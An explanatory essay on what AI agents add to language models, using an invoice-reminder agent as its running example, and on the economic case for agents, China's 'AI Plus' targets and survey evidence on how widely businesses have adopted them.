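# From language models to AI agents: integrating AI into the economy, and the reliability of agents

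## What an agent adds to a language model

An AI agent is a system in which an artificial intelligence model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through software tools and uses the result to choose the next. Agents developed out of chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer questions and write text for a person to use. Companies and governments that want AI at work in every industry now look more to agents than to chatbots, and after agents to robots and driverless vehicles, because most work in an economy is not answering questions. Whether they are right depends on how much work organisations have handed over to agents and how dependably agents do it. Answering either question requires defining some terms first, partly because people use "agent" and "adoption" to mean very different things.

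### The model on its own

A large language model (LLM) is a model trained to continue text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each numbered by its place in the model's vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, called the prompt, the model computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. To produce a chatbot's answer, the software repeats this a few hundred times and turns the tokens back into words. LLMs are the best-known kind of foundation model, a large model that a developer trains on broad data and adapts to many uses. Other foundation models work with images, sound or the movements of a robot.

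Suppose the office manager of a small firm notices that a customer has not paid. She types the customer's name, the amount and the due date into a chatbot and asks for a polite reminder. The LLM writes the reminder but does nothing else. She still has to look up the address, send the email and note in the accounts that a reminder went out. If the draft is bad, she can delete it before anyone else sees it.

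A user can ask an agent to find the invoices more than 30 days overdue, write to those customers, and record what it sent. The agent may use the same LLM as a chatbot, but it adds a harness, the software around the model that lets it read files, call tools and act. The harness runs the model repeatedly in a loop.

### The loop, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the mechanism works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An invoice agent would work the same way.

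The harness first assembles the context, which is everything the model receives in one call. It includes the manager's instruction as the goal, any standing orders from the firm (such as never writing to a customer who disputes a bill), and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and the details that a request must supply. In Codex, the context also specifies which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission.

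The model then outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness executes, such as a database query or a payment. The model "chooses" an action only in the sense that it outputs text that names a tool and gives its inputs. Here the first output would be a request to search the accounts for unpaid invoices due before a certain date. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the context and sends the full context back to the model.

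If the search returns four invoices and one customer's entry has no email address, that gap becomes part of the text the model continues. A likely next output is a request to search the contacts file, even though no programmer wrote a rule for that case. In later calls, the agent sends the first email, records it in the accounts and moves on to the second customer.

The run ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool call, such as a report that three reminders were sent and one customer had no address. Control then returns to the manager. Many harnesses also stop the run after a set number of rounds, which Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes as a common precaution. The ordinary stopping rule includes no check on the work, so the run can end even if the model has missed a customer.

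A long run can also fill the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens for one call, because each result adds to the context. Bolin explains that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a threshold. If the invoice agent's shorter version left out the second email, the agent might send that customer another one. This is a good reason to have the agent check the accounts before it writes to anyone, because shortening the context doesn't change the entries there.

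The steps differ a good deal in what they leave behind:

| Step in the invoice task | Does it change anything outside the conversation? | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search the accounts for overdue invoices | No | Nothing to undo |
| Look up a customer's address | No | Nothing to undo |
| Draft the reminder | No | Yes, by deleting the draft |
| Send the email | Yes | No; the firm can only send a correction |
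| Record the reminder in the accounts | Yes | Usually, if a bookkeeper notices the error |
| Report back to the manager | No, until she acts on it | She can ask again |

Willison (2025), in *Agents*, cites the engineer Chip Huyen's distinction between read-only actions and write actions. The chatbot has no write actions, while the invoice agent has two. A wrong entry in the accounts is a nuisance, but a demand for money sent to a customer who has already paid is more serious because it can't be taken back.

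An agent consists of a model and a harness. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as picking a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at. The models' average pass rates ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, while the harnesses' averages ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%.

Individual pairings of model and harness varied more than those averages suggest. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, passed 64.7% of attempts in a harness called Hermes and 53.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code. On the restaurant task, eight of its nine attempts in Codex failed only because the answer did not name its source files, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. OpenClaw ranked first among the harnesses, but by only 0.01 percentage points, and several of the paper's authors maintain it, so that ranking is worth very little. The gap between models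 is far too wide to raise the same doubt. All five harnesses are finished products, so the comparison does not measure how much a harness adds over having none, though no model could have opened a file without one.

### Why it became workable

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s, and by the 1990s programs called agents were monitoring networks and comparing prices. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes the two main designs of that period. Reactive agents followed "if this, then that" rules and could cope only with situations their designers had fully considered. Deliberative agents reasoned over a symbolic description of the world, but it was hard to produce an accurate description in time to use it. An invoice agent of either kind would have needed a programmer to foresee the missing address. Today's agents differ from the older ones mainly because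 an LLM can work from a loose instruction in ordinary language and a messy set of records.

Early LLMs were still awkward to put in a loop, because developers had to get them to write commands as plain text, which software could not always read. In June 2023 OpenAI added "function calling" to the interface that other programs use to access its models. The developer describes the available functions, and the model returns a function's name and arguments in a fixed format. In September 2024 the company released a preview of o1, the first of its reasoning models, which it had trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to produce a long chain of working before the answer. In a loop, the model can use that working to compare a tool's result with the plan before the next call.

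Two months later Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to data and tools. With it, the maker of an accounting program can build one connector instead of one for every agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025, and 20 of them supported MCP.

Developers meanwhile began to train models on whole tasks. OpenAI trained Deep Research, a browsing agent released in February 2025, using reinforcement learning on questions that take many searches to answer. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task in a mock workspace, a grader scores the outcome, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring sequences of tool calls more likely. Building these workspaces is now a business. Parsewave, which employs many of the ShellBench authors, has built them for leading AI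 laboratories. It is hard to tell how much each of these steps contributed to the progress, because they reached users in the same products.

### What counts as an agent

There is no generally accepted definition of an agent. In 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings called the question of what an agent is "embarrassing" for their own field, in a passage quoted in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, counts anything that senses its environment and acts on it, which includes a thermostat. OpenAI's definition emphasizes independence from the user, and Anthropic's emphasizes the model's control over its own process. An Anthropic employee quoted by Willison (2025) defined agents as "models using tools in a loop".

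*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) argues that definitions centred on LLMs overlook much of the other research on agents. The OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) examines which features existing definitions share. China's government has its own official definition.

Definitions of an agent disagree about borderline cases such as chatbots with web search. A chatbot that runs one search and summarises the results has no real loop. Many now search, read the results and search again, which is a full loop with tools that only read. These products are agents by the "tools in a loop" test, but Staufer and colleagues leave them out of their index, which admits only systems that have write access to a computer and can reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.

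In the opposite case, a scripted workflow with one model call, the system acts but the model chooses only the wording. Every night a program pulls the overdue invoices, has an LLM write a message for each one, emails the messages and logs them. It does everything the invoice agent does, including sending emails that nobody can recall. Anthropic calls this a workflow because code written in advance fixes the path, and notes that workflows are more predictable on well-defined tasks. Older automation does the same job with a form letter and no model. When an address is missing, the script does whatever its programmer wrote for that case, or it breaks. Vendors often blur the line between workflows and agents. In 13 of the 30 products in the index, the customer typically lays out a workflow and puts agent-like steps inside it.

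A coding assistant that asks before each edit still runs the full loop and can write to files. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, would exclude it, because its definition of an autonomous agent requires that the system act without needing approval for every step. That is a reasonable definition of autonomy but a poor test of whether something is an agent at all, since the user can often turn the approvals off, and it would be odd if changing a setting turned a program into an agent.

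Autonomy is better treated as a matter of degree. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by the user's role. Suppose a manager uses an agent to handle invoices. At the lowest level of autonomy, she is an operator who picks the invoices and asks for help with each. As a collaborator, she splits the list with the agent. As a consultant, she comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions. As an approver, she hears from it only at risky moments, such as before it sends an email. At the highest level, she is an observer who watches the log.

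On this view, an agent's autonomy is separate from its capability and from the range of things it can do. Feng and colleagues give the example of a highly autonomous agent that runs all day without supervision but can do very little, because its only tool is a calculator.

The deployer (the organisation that puts an agent to work, as distinct from the developer that built the model) partly decides what the agent may do without approval. In HubSpot's Breeze, which Staufer and colleagues examined, business customers choose which actions need approval. Actions need it by default, but agents that start automatically in the background can run without it. ChatGPT offers most levels of autonomy through a single text box, so a user may not realise that a request will have consequences. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which some users misjudged when they had to take over, and hesitated to give instructions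 because they could not tell how far the agent would go.

### Agents with bodies

An embodied system is an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a robot or a driverless car. It also runs a loop, in which sensors supply the context, motors carry out the action, and the next sensor reading shows the result. It doesn't have to contain an LLM. Lassiter and Bent describe a kind of test in which someone asks which room the blue couch is in, and the system has to move through the house until it finds the couch. A model that answers questions about a photograph can't move around to see more than the photograph shows.

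Delays and mistakes are more serious when an agent controls a physical machine than when it works only in software. An invoice agent can pause for a minute between calls without harm, but a car keeps moving while its computer works. Software developers can often undo a mistake by restoring files from a backup, which isn't possible when a robot drops a glass.

### Four things called adoption

Surveys and press releases use "adoption" for at least four situations, which the invoice agent can illustrate. Access means that staff could use an agent because the firm's software licence includes one. In a pilot, a clerk tries it on fifty invoices for a month and checks every email. In production use, it writes to real customers as part of normal business, though perhaps for only one branch or only when someone remembers to use it. Integration means that AI does a regular part of the organisation's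 work. The agent sends reminders every week, the firm has rearranged the clerk's job accordingly, and someone would notice within days if the agent stopped.

In a survey of 1,993 companies by the consultancy McKinsey in June and July 2025, 62% of respondents said their organisations were "at least experimenting" with agents. Staufer and colleagues cite the survey with a warning about hype and conflicts of interest. "At least experimenting" covers both the clerk with her fifty invoices and a firm that could no longer collect its debts without the agent. The share of surveyed firms that had integrated agents was therefore at most 62%, but the figure doesn't show how much lower it was.

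## The argument that agents are the route into every industry

The case for moving from chatbots to agents, and from agents to robots, rests on four premises:

1. A model that only answers leaves people to carry out the work, so its gains stay small and spread thinly.
2. Much of an economy's value lies in processes with many steps, which cross several departments and computer systems.
3. Agents can carry out such processes.
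4. Farming, manufacturing, energy and transport also involve physical work, which takes machines that sense and act.

If all of these claims are true, AI will enter every industry through agents and embodied systems rather than better chatbots. Few people defend all of them. Consultancies and software companies mostly argue from office work, while the Chinese government's plans give factories, farms and robots a large place.

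### The "gen AI paradox"

The consultancy McKinsey gives the clearest business version of this argument in *Seizing the agentic AI advantage*, published about two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. In McKinsey's surveys, more than 78% of companies used generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) in at least one business function, yet more than 80% reported no material contribution to earnings. McKinsey calls this the "gen AI paradox".

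Its explanation is based on where companies use the technology. Horizontal uses are general tools for all staff, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Microsoft's office software that nearly 70% of Fortune 500 companies use. These tools spread fast because a company can often add one by extending an existing contract. But if an assistant saves each of 10,000 employees ten minutes a day, the savings won't show up in the company's accounts. Vertical uses serve one business function, such as assessing loans, and could affect earnings directly. McKinsey says fewer than 10% of them get past the pilot stage, and even those usually help with only one isolated step.

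McKinsey argues that agents can fix this by running a vertical process from start to finish. In its example of an imaginary call centre, chatbots that help staff find articles and draft replies improve productivity by 5 to 10%. Adding agents to the existing process to sort requests and settle the simple ones saves 20 to 40% of the time. If managers rebuild the process around agents that spot a failed payment and issue the refund themselves, up to 80% of common incidents need no human, and resolution takes 60 to 90% less time.

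These estimates are for a hypothetical call centre. The real cases in the same publication are weaker. A bank replacing 400 pieces of old software cut time and effort by more than half, but only in the teams that adopted agents early. A market research firm expected to save over $3 million a year with a system that was not yet in production. Another bank had a proof of concept for writing credit-risk memos, with a "potential" productivity gain of 20 to 60%. McKinsey's AI division, QuantumBlack, worked on these projects and sells similar ones, so the firm has a commercial interest in both the paradox it describes and the solution it proposes.

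### Why developers favour agents

Model developers have commercial reasons to like the argument. It is hard to earn much from a model alone when several companies sell models of similar quality and the price of a given level of capability keeps falling. An agent connected to a customer's accounts, contacts file and email system takes far longer to replace than a chatbot, which the customer can swap for another in an afternoon.

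The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are otherwise sceptical of fast change, describe the shift from models to products in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They see OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, mainly as a product improvement because it chose automatically when to use a slower reasoning model. Before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of users used such models on any given day, almost a year after they first appeared in ChatGPT. OpenAI also sends engineers to work inside customers' businesses, including the tractor maker John Deere, where they worked with farmers on personalised recommendations for applying pesticide.

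The low prices may not last. In *Toward a Mature AI Economy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Yinuo Geng of the research firm Gartner argues that developers now charge artificially low prices. If prices rise to cover costs, companies that constantly run agents to speed up existing processes would see their margins shrink. McKinsey similarly warns that the recurring costs of generative AI can exceed the cost of building it, whereas running a conventional IT system for a year typically costs 10 to 20% of what it cost to build. Agents may still be worth buying, but a pilot run at today's prices is a poor guide to the cost of relying on them for ten years.

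### China's "AI Plus" policy

The most ambitious government version of the argument comes from China's State Council, the executive branch of the country's government, in *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). This policy directive, addressed to every ministry and provincial government, covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. It follows the 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy, in which AI was only the eleventh item, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs.

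The State Council wants AI broadly integrated into the six fields by 2027, with the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and agents above 70%. It wants that rate to exceed 90% by 2030, and China to have fully entered an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

Agents appear throughout the plan. The State Council wants them widely used in software, finance, law, transport, logistics and trade, and in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. It also wants companies to sell "Agent as a Service", which lets customers rent agents instead of building them. It asks for smart machinery, drones and robots in farming, and smart manufacturing equipment in industry. To support these goals, it promises public funding and government purchasing, and it wants rules that tolerate failed trials.

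The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, notes that the plan gives no guidance on how to measure penetration for its 70% target. Geopolitechs takes the target to mean that AI assistants and devices become daily necessities for more than 70% of people in China, much as mobile payments did between 2015 and 2018, but an official could just as well count firms or devices.

The target covers both agents and smart devices, and the State Council's examples of smart devices include AI-equipped smartphones, computers, cars and watches. Depending on how the rate is calculated, China could pass 70% because people replaced their phones, even if the use of agents didn't grow. Of access, pilots, production use and integration, the target could measure little more than access, although it appears in a sentence about "broad and deep integration".

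Follow-up plans for single sectors set more countable goals. The manufacturing plan, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, sets targets of 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical applications by 2027. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, highlights the plan's emphasis on agents as well as generative AI. But a developer can release an industrial agent that hardly any factory uses, so even the number of agents is a weak measure of integration. For energy, the National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration, in *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025), want embodied AI used in key real-world settings. China followed these plans with rules for agents themselves in May 2026.

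The vagueness is partly deliberate, because the State Council lets regions and institutions act according to local conditions. China's record with such plans is decent but uneven. The United States Studies Centre credits Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, with success in electric vehicles, rail equipment and renewable power, but finds more mixed results in aviation and computer chips.

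The United States has set no such target. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also treats slow adoption by large organisations as a bottleneck, but it mainly proposes looser regulation and supervised trials, along with an export strategy meant to keep allies on American technology. The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 works sector by sector, as China's plan does, and includes support for agents in fields such as manufacturing and pharmaceuticals. The European Union's numerical goal predates today's agents. It is for 75% of companies to use cloud computing, big-data analysis or AI by 2030, so a firm that only rents accounting software online could count towards it.

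All three governments want AI in ordinary industries, but only China has set a national percentage target that includes agents. CSIS's Geng thinks China's broad experimentation may move it further towards a mature AI economy, even though much of the adoption is inefficient. She recommends that the United States write policy for particular industries, because drug manufacturing and driverless cars have little in common.

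### Small gains from chatbots

McKinsey's paradox supports the case for agents only if chatbots earn companies little because they don't act. McKinsey's own list of obstacles makes that doubtful. Of its six reasons why vertical uses stay in pilots, only one is about the limits of language models, which made mistakes, ran only when prompted, handled long processes poorly and had little memory. The other five are scattered projects, a lack of ready-made products, AI teams cut off from the rest of the business, poor data, and resistance from staff and middle managers.

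An agent doesn't need a prompt at every step, which removes one limitation. But it can still make the model's mistakes, and it depends more on good data than a chatbot does. For example, if a contacts file still lists a customer's old address, an agent with only that file will use that address, while a clerk who knows the customer moved last spring will ignore it.

Models that only advise can also bring measurable gains. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies that found productivity gains in customer support and software development. In the customer-support study, the tool suggested replies and human staff decided what to send. The premise holds for general assistants used across a whole company, where small savings are hard to find, but not for every model that answers questions.

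### Where the value in a process lies

It's plausible that much valuable work crosses several systems. In McKinsey's credit-memo case, bank staff drew on at least ten data sources and spent weeks on the documents. But the value of such a process is different from the value of automating part of it.

Suppose a loan takes 50 working days to approve. Staff spend 10 of them writing the memo, and the other 40 go to waiting for documents from the customer and for a committee to meet. If an agent writes the memo ten times faster, approval takes 41 days. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the total time by a factor *s*, the process takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* times as long as before. Here *p* is 0.2, so even an agent that wrote the memo instantly would shorten the process by only a fifth. The bank would save staff time, but the customer would still wait 40 days.

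Kapoor and Narayanan say they repeatedly find that earlier software has already sped up much of what software can easily speed up, and that regulation or other outside constraints keep the remaining bottlenecks in place. They add that in law and scientific research, faster work can feed an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, each has more to read and neither gains an advantage.

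McKinsey proposes redesigning the whole process so that the agent also chases the missing documents and the committee sees only unusual cases. That could remove much of the waiting, but besides installing software, the bank would have to persuade the committee, and possibly its regulator, to accept the change.

### What agents can do

The claim that agents can carry out long processes has become much easier to defend. In May 2026 Google said that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in *AI as Normal Technology*, examined Google's claim and found that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long. Google had not published the prompt, the code or the logs, and had not checked whether the agents copied an existing system from the internet. Many such systems exist, because writing a toy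 operating system is a common student project.

The same critics still counted the experiment as part of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. That is a considerable concession from people who expect AI to spread slowly. But the evidence covers only certain kinds of tasks, and a company that hands its invoices to an agent also needs to know how often the agent will get them wrong. Even the best model in ShellBench failed more than a third of its attempts, and customers would soon complain if a firm got that share of its invoices wrong.

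For much routine work, a company doesn't need an agent. McKinsey concedes that simple automation is enough for standard, repetitive processes such as payroll, travel expenses and password resets. A script that pays 400 salaries applies the same rules every month, costs almost nothing to run and is easy to audit. An agent would cost more and might make an odd decision.

Defenders of agents reply that scripts fail on exceptions, such as the invoice customer with no email address, and that exceptions make up much of the expensive human work in a process. This is a fair point, but exceptions are also where mistakes are hardest to spot, because no simple rule determines the right answer. A sensible design often uses a script for the ordinary invoices and an agent or a person for the rest. A company that works this way might use a good deal of AI without putting much of it in charge of a whole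 process.

The phrase "from models to agents" may also overstate the shift away from models, since agents got better largely because models did. In ShellBench, changing the model altered the results far more than changing the harness. The Chinese plans don't treat models and agents as alternatives. The State Council asks for better basic models alongside more agents, and the manufacturing plan calls for three to five general-purpose models in deep use in factories.

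So the shift is partly one of emphasis, and a company that built an elaborate harness around a weak model would have misunderstood it. The change is larger for companies that deploy agents. Besides training its staff, as it would for a chatbot, a firm that buys an agent has to decide, however good the model is, which records the agent may alter, whose approval it needs and who will notice when it goes wrong.

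### Industries that handle physical things

The claim that "physical industries need embodied systems" confuses an industry with its physical work. That work does need machines, since no language model can pick a strawberry or replace a cable. But a farm also has to plan, buy, sell and keep records. OpenAI's engineers brought AI to farming through pesticide advice, which a farmer can follow with the sprayer he already has.

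Manufacturing shows the same thing over a longer period. The factories that McElheran and colleagues studied were using AI to make predictions or recommendations from data years before ChatGPT. One use they describe is software that inspects photographs of finished products for defects. Factories that used AI also tended to invest more in industrial robots, so software can create demand for machines. But the inspection software is useful even in factories without robots.

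The premise therefore holds for work that involves moving and changing things, which is a large part of farming, construction and care. Whether robots can do this work outside controlled settings has to be tested. For the rest of the work in those industries, the case for embodied systems adds nothing to the case for software.

### Why organisations change slowly

Even if agents can do the work, companies may take a long time to let them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict that AI's transformative economic effects will take decades. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, general-purpose technologies that many industries can use in many ways.

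*AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, early users learn to work with those products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. In Narayanan's slides of the same title, the capability is an LLM, the product is an AI code editor, and the early users are individuals making simple apps. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can move. Better models help most with the first stage, and the last often requires many people to agree on a change.

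The electrification of factories is the standard example. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else, including the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine, and they gained little. The large gains came decades later, when each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the factory around the flow of work. Adding an agent to an otherwise unchanged call centre looks a lot like replacing the steam engine with one large motor.

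Developers can now put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of users overnight, which makes adoption look faster than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because diffusion depends on how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. They cite a survey in which most American doctors reported using AI. Many used it to transcribe notes, and the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

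*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why measured productivity can fall when firms first adopt a technology like AI. The technology needs investments, such as new procedures and training, that national accounts measure badly. A clerk who works 1,000 hours a year might handle 1,000 invoices. In the first year with a new system, she spends 100 of those hours reorganising the work and handles only 900. Measured productivity falls by 10%, because the statistics count her hours but not the better procedure she has produced. In the second year she handles 1,200, and the statistics attribute the whole improvement to that year's labour. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, tracing a J over time. After correcting American data for such investments in computer hardware and software, the paper estimates that productivity at the end of 2017 was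 15.9% above the official level.

McElheran and colleagues looked for the J-curve inside individual businesses, using Census Bureau surveys of tens of thousands of American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. At first, productivity was 1.33% lower for each additional standard deviation on their index of AI use. They estimated a much larger loss, about 44%, for businesses whose adoption depended on having staff with AI skills, but they do not consider that loss typical. The early adopters that survived went on to grow faster than other firms.

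These losses were mostly real rather than an effect of accounting. Inventories of half-finished goods grew and factories shed workers. Older factories suffered most, and about half of their productivity loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well before. The data stop before generative AI, so they can't be used to predict how deep the dip will be for agents. But they do suggest a second explanation for the "gen AI paradox". If companies tend to lose money on any general-purpose technology in its early years, then the 80% with no visible earnings from AI would be unsurprising, whether they used agents or models that only answer questions.

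McKinsey accepts the main point of this objection. Its largest predicted gains depend on rebuilding processes "from the ground up", and it expects the main difficulty to be human rather than technical. The two sides disagree about how long the rebuilding will take.

### Replies to the slow-diffusion objection

The strongest reply is that agents are spreading slowly because they aren't yet capable enough. A firm can hire a skilled immigrant without redesigning itself around her. She learns its habits, uses its existing software and asks a colleague when something looks wrong. If an agent could do all of that, the firm could take it on just as easily. On this view, firms have to rebuild processes around agents because agents are still poor substitutes for workers, and they will need to do so less as agents improve.

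The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes a similar position. Its *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The group expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within 2 to 10 years, eventually producing models so capable that today's estimates of their limits will be irrelevant. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the main obstacles lie outside the AI systems, so better design can't remove them, though they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

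Both sides are right about different industries. In an office where mistakes are the only obstacle to using agents, a more reliable agent could spread quickly. Air traffic control, by contrast, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out. Better technology has been available for a long time, and a more capable agent would face the same institutional obstacles.

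Agents may also spread without existing companies reforming themselves. McElheran and colleagues found that young firms coped better with AI than old ones, especially start-ups with a growth strategy. A new firm has no old processes to dismantle. The State Council wants to cultivate "AI-native" companies, which are built around AI from the start. Such firms could take customers from slower rivals within a few years in software or online retail. This would be much harder in electricity supply, hospitals or government, where a newcomer often can't simply start operating.

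## How far agents have been integrated

The best official count of AI use in business comes from the U.S. Census Bureau, which asks a nationally representative sample of firms every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The survey's main question covers every kind of AI and doesn't separate agents from chatbots. From mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, the share answering yes stayed between 17 and 20%, and it was 19.8% in the last of those rounds, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

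In November 2025 the Bureau broadened its question about AI use. It had asked about AI "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. It now asks about AI "in any business function", so a bakery counts if its owner had a chatbot polish one letter last week. The figure is therefore closer to a measure of occasional use than of integration. It also can't be added to the older series, so Poleg charts the results for the two wordings separately.

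Firms' plans have predicted their later use of AI fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and actual use had reached about that level by the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). For the first half of 2026, the share with such plans was just over 20%, close to the share the Bureau found using AI in May. In the survey rounds up to May, 20 to 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, so firms expect use to rise by a few percentage points.

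Large firms use AI more than small ones, so the adoption rate also depends on whether one counts firms or jobs. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure doesn't measure how many employees use AI. If nine shops have five employees each, a factory has 55, and only the factory uses AI, then 10% of firms use it but the weighted figure is 55%, even if only one person in the factory uses it. Among firms with AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Bureau asked about.

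### Why other surveys find more AI

Counting workers instead of firms more than doubles the measured rate of AI use. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares the Census Bureau's figure of 18% of firms with a survey of individuals, about 41% of whom used generative AI for work in November 2025. Part of the gap arises because large firms employ more people but get no extra weight in a count of firms. Some of it may also arise because staff use chatbots without telling the person who completes the Census Bureau's survey.

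Executives report even higher AI use. *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms, which four national teams conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese summary of the results, 69% of firms used some AI technology, as did 78% of those in the United States. The US figure is more than four times the Census Bureau's for the same winter. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and 28% never used it.

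Some economists think the Census Bureau's old question was too restrictive, because respondents could hardly know what "producing goods or services" covered. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* explains that the bureau's defenders reply that only a government can draw a representative sample of firms, including those with no interest in technology. The defenders have the better case when the aim is to measure AI use in every industry, since a sample that leans towards firms keen on technology will overstate its use. None of these surveys is relevant to China's target of 70% by 2027.

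### How many organisations use agents

Several organisations have asked about agents in particular. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of McKinsey's yearly survey. Gartner (2025) surveyed managers of business software, and its *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* draws on a separate survey of technology executives. Two more surveys cover small American businesses. Goldman Sachs surveyed graduates of its training programme for owners, as reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the polling company Ipsos surveyed workers, as reported in MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*.

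| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 1,719 people in 97 countries | "Scaling" agents in at least one business function | 40% at firms with revenue above $1 billion, 22% at smaller ones |
| Gartner, May–June 2025 | 360 IT managers at organisations with 250 or more staff | Piloting, deploying or having deployed some form of agent | 75% |
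| The same | The same | Considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight | 15% |
| Gartner, 2026 edition of its executive survey | Technology executives | Having deployed agents | 17% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 (The Tribune) | Small-business owners who use AI | Using agentic AI | 18% |
| Chamber Foundation and Ipsos, 2026 (MHL News) | Small-business workers who use AI | Automating workflows with minimal human involvement | 6% |

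Much of the spread from 6 to 75% comes from differing definitions. Gartner got 75% when it counted every pilot of anything called an agent, and 15% from the same respondents when it counted only agents that work unsupervised. McKinsey's definition, which falls between these two, requires a system that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself, but respondents decide whether their own product qualifies. Both firms sell advice about AI and have an interest in the subject looking important.

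McKinsey's figure for large firms is still the best evidence that agents are spreading, because the same question was asked a year earlier and the figure rose from 27% to 40%. With 595 respondents from large firms in 2026, chance alone would rarely produce a rise that big. The figure for smaller firms didn't change. However, a firm counts if it is "scaling" agents in just one function, and no single function comes near 40%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that among all respondents, 12% were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. A typical large firm in the 40% probably has agents at work in one or two departments.

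Chatbots remain more widely deployed than agents. McKinsey found that 47% of organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, against about 20% for agents. Among the Goldman Sachs graduates, 86% use AI but only 15% say they have fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). These owners chose to attend a business course and don't represent small firms in general, so their low rate of full integration is more informative than their high rate of use.

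### What agents in production look like

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners about what they had built, then kept the 86 survey answers that concerned systems in production or pilot use. Accenture, Amazon, Google, IBM and other companies supported the work with gifts, and some of the researchers work at IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

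Of the 60 practitioners who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes fewer than ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. In four steps, an invoice agent could search the accounts, look up an address, send one reminder and record it, but it would then have to stop with three customers still on the list.

Engineers on 16 of the 20 interviewed teams had also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one team's agent prepares requests to medical insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The model decides how to carry out each task but not which task comes next. Under Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents, such a system is mostly a workflow, so many "agents in production" are borderline cases.

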